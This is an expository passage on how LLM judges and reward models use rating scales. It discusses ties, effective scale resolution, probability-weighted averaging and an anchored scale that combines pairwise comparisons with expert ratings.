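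Clustered ratings also make answers harder to tell apart. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated answers from 1 to 5 and scored the better answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raises the figure to 92.6%, so more than 40% of the pairs were ties. A finer scale helps less than its range suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) calculate that judges use a scale from 0 to 100 as if it had 7 to 12 levels. A verdict of good or bad, the format closest to a reject option, left several answers tied for first place on 77% to 78% of prompts. But when the team fine-tuned 66 models on data selected using the different formats, they detected no advantage for any format.

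Averaging can recover much of the lost resolution. A judge that reports its most likely rating gives a 4 whether its remaining 40% probability is on 5 or on 3. Weighting the ratings by their probabilities, as *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes, gives 4.4 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. Song and colleagues averaged eight scores for each answer, which cut ties from 8.2% to 0.47%. Averaging doesn't correct a judge's severity, though. In *RewardVerse* (2026), most of six video reward models, including some that produced continuous scores, gave scores that were bunched in a narrow range or were clearly above or below the human ratings.

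These measurements are a good argument against using ratings to rank similar answers. They are a weaker argument against using them for the zero, because comparisons have no zero to offer in their place. Zhao and colleagues' solution is to use each kind of judgement for what it does best. Comparisons determine a latent quality q for each painting, and paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on serve as anchors. The final score is

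s = 1 + 4σ(aq + b)

where the anchors determine a, which sets the unit, and b, which sets the zero. Experts never compared paintings from different categories, such as landscapes and figures, so the categories had the same problem as prompts, and the anchors put them on one scale. The team computed the scores with two different statistical methods. The results differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and by 0.28 without. Other experts might have placed the anchors elsewhere, and Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a scale that these experts agree on, not a universal one.
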